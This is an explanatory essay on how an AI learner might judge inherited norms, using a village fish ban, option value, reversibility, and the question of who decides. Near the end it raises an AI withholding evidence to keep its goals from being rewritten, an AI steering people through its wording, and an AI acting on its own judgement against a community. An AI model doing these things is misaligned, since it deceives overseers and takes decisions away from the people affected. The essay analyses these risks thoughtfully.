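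The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Perfect information would reduce the village's average cost from 2 to 0.86, so it is worth 1.14. The weaker trial is worth nothing, because no result would change the decision. A trial at this price would be worthwhile only if it detected a real effect at least 11 times out of 12.

The learner can't get the 2 and the 20 from the evidence about illness, because they depend on what the villagers care about. If poor families had little else to eat in summer, the loss from keeping the ban might be 10, and dropping it would then be better.

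### Slow and rare harms

Many real trials are as weak as the second one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for complications they haven't seen yet. If a complication hasn't occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, its risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 60 villagers eat the fish all summer and none becomes seriously ill, the risk of serious illness could still be as high as about 3/60, or 5%.

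Suppose the true risk is 1 in 100 per person each summer. A trial with 69 people would then have a 50% chance of seeing no cases, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. This is the weaker trial in the table. To have an 11 in 12 chance of seeing at least one case, the trial would need about 250 people, and two or three of them would probably become seriously ill. The trial's assumed downside of 0.5 has to include that harm, so it may be much too low. Ordinary stomach upsets would also make the result harder to interpret.

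Adding people to a trial doesn't help if the harm is slow. If a toxin takes ten years to damage the liver, a one-summer trial will miss the damage even if the whole country takes part. The learner could look for an earlier sign, such as the toxin in people's blood, or test the fish instead of the villagers.

A trial is therefore most useful for norms whose effects are quick and common, such as a way of smoking arrow shafts. A trial in which nothing goes wrong is least reassuring for norms that guard against floods, epidemics or slow poisoning. People may also be most tempted to drop these norms, because most people who keep them have never seen the danger.

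### Waiting, undoing and replacing

Sometimes a learner can get better evidence by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains how economists value waiting when a choice is irreversible, using the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Someone who waits and then preserves the forest gets 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while someone who waits and then clears it gets 140 either way. At even odds, committing now to preserving the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 230, because the forest can still be cleared if it turns out not to be valuable. If nobody will ever find out how valuable the forest is, waiting gains nothing.

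Whether to wait also depends on how people would learn more. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting to develop land if the information will arrive whether or not people develop it, but strengthens the case for some development if they can learn only by developing it. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed.

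The fish ban is like the forest, because a laboratory can test the fish while the ban stays in force. A tennis club's rule about white clothing is more like the oil company's case, because the club may have to relax the rule to find out whether its members would stop looking out for one another without it. Fisher and Hanemann also stress that irreversibility is a disadvantage to weigh against an action's benefits, rather than a reason to rule it out.

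If the village can undo its decision, dropping the ban may be the better choice. Suppose people would notice the illness after losing 2 points to it, and could then restore the ban at the usual loss of 2. Wrongly dropping the ban would lose them 4 points instead of 20, so the average loss from dropping it would be 3/7 × 4, or about 1.7, which is less than the 2 they lose by keeping it. This works only if someone is watching for illness and people would obey the ban again. Restoring a norm can be much harder than repealing a law, because each person must believe the others will follow it again. A craft can disappear for good when the last people who know it die.

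Keeping a norm can also have irreversible effects. According to the OECD chapter, delaying action on climate change may avoid wasted spending but lets warming continue. Similarly, waiting for better evidence about footbinding would have irreversibly harmed each girl whose family bound her feet in the meantime.

A village can also change a norm in part, for example by allowing the fish only for adults or only in one of the two months. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modification when people can choose how far to go. If a small change reveals nearly everything, the village has little reason to make a large one before seeing the result.

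Partial change works well for the fish because each person's illness depends mainly on what that person eats. It works badly for conventions, because their effects depend on what other people do. Having a tenth of drivers drive on the right wouldn't show whether the rule suits Britain, and a family that gave up footbinding alone couldn't have learned what would happen if everyone did. Small changes can also be misleadingly safe, as when a village drops its silly rules one at a time.

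If the village replaces the ban with a functional equivalent, nobody needs to find out whether the ban works. Suppose the village loses 1 point a summer by using a simple test for toxins, which detects 95% of the dangerous fish. If the ban was preventing illness, which has a probability of 3/7, the remaining 5% of the risk loses the village another point. The average loss is 1 + 3/7 × 1, or 1.43, compared with 2 for keeping the ban. But the learner has to know which functions the ban serves. If the fish breed in summer and the ban also lets them recover, villagers who test every fish could still empty the river by fishing through the breeding season.

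### Who decides

So far the learner has been calculating what would be best for the village. Whether it should act on the answer is a separate question. It could follow local norms without judging them, report its doubts and let the community decide, or act on its own estimate.

An AI system that simply follows local norms is predictable and can't reason its way into a mistake. In the fish example, it would do the right thing without any calculation. It also leaves people in charge of their own customs. However, it would follow the wage ban as faithfully as the rule about hot pans, and it wouldn't tell a village that it was giving up good food for no reason.

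A system that reports its doubts would tell the villagers that the ban may do nothing, explain the evidence and suggest testing the fish. The villagers can then tell it what it doesn't know, such as how much they would miss the fish or that their grandparents introduced the ban after a bad summer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar practice in human contracts, where people sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or to have a court fill it in. The designers of an AI system could likewise leave some questions about its goals open and return to them later.

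How an AI system reports its uncertainty can affect what people decide. Bostrom and Ord describe a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When it was described as one in which 400 would die, only 22% chose it. The villagers might similarly respond differently to "the ban probably does nothing" and "there is a 43% chance that the ban is protecting your children", although both are accurate. An AI system could therefore largely determine their decision through its wording. It should at least give both descriptions, along with the probability and consequences of each mistake.

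The learner might also have a motive to slant the report. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that expects people to rewrite its goals might withhold information to keep the ones it has. A learner that already treated the ban as valuable could do this by leaving out the evidence against it.

"The community" may also be the wrong judge. When the learner asks about the wage ban, managers might speak for the whole firm, and six-year-old girls had no say in footbinding. A learner that reports only to whoever is in charge will often report to the people who benefit from the norm. It needs to reach the people the norm burdens, preferably in a way that doesn't expose them to punishment for answering.

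An AI system has the strongest case for acting on its own estimate when there is no time to ask, or when the people it would ask are causing the harm. It will also make fewer mistakes if its estimates are better than the community's. But a system that acted alone would be deciding for everyone how to weigh, for example, a poor family's hunger against a rich family's stomach ache. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, economists have shown that people's separate judgements of their own welfare can't settle this. It takes a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that judgement will go against some people's values.

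The kind of action also matters. A kitchen robot that stops folding napkins into triangles has changed only its own conduct, and the manager can tell it to start again. A robot that stops calling "behind" puts other people at risk. An assistant that refuses to help a firm punish a woman for discussing her pay leaves the firm's ban on such discussions in place, and everyone can see the refusal. That is much easier to justify than secretly deleting the rule from the staff handbook. For most other norms, reporting is the better default, and the system should follow the norm while people decide. However, the longer they take, the more a harmful norm hurts the people who live under it.

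### The same system in many places

Suppose 1,000 villages have similar bans, all of which work, and each village has a different adviser with a 10% chance of wrongly recommending that it drop the ban. About 100 villages will make the mistake. Their neighbours will still have the ban, so people can compare the two groups and see what went wrong. If one AI system instead advises all 1,000 villages and makes the same judgement everywhere, there is a 90% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of mistaken villages is 100 in both cases, but in the second case there may be no village left with the ban for comparison.

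Because the system advises many villages, it could also help expose the mistake. Ten villages of 25 people could pool their results to run a trial with 250, which none could run alone. The system could advise a few willing villages to relax the ban while others kept it, and track illness in both groups. The villages would have to agree to this, and their rivers would have to be similar enough for a fair comparison.

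A widely used system that never questions norms could also keep unwanted ones in place, because norms often change when enough people ignore them. Suppose a custom of giving expensive wedding presents would collapse once half of the presents were cheap, and AI assistants choose 60% of all presents. If the assistants always follow the custom, at most 40% of presents can be cheap, so the custom will survive even if every guest wants it to end. An assistant that copied what people did would then be learning partly from other assistants, and would overestimate the custom's popularity.

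The assistants could avoid this by asking each guest what they would give if everyone else spent less too, and publishing the total. If most guests would prefer cheap presents, they could agree to change together, much as the Chinese families did when they promised not to bind their daughters' feet.
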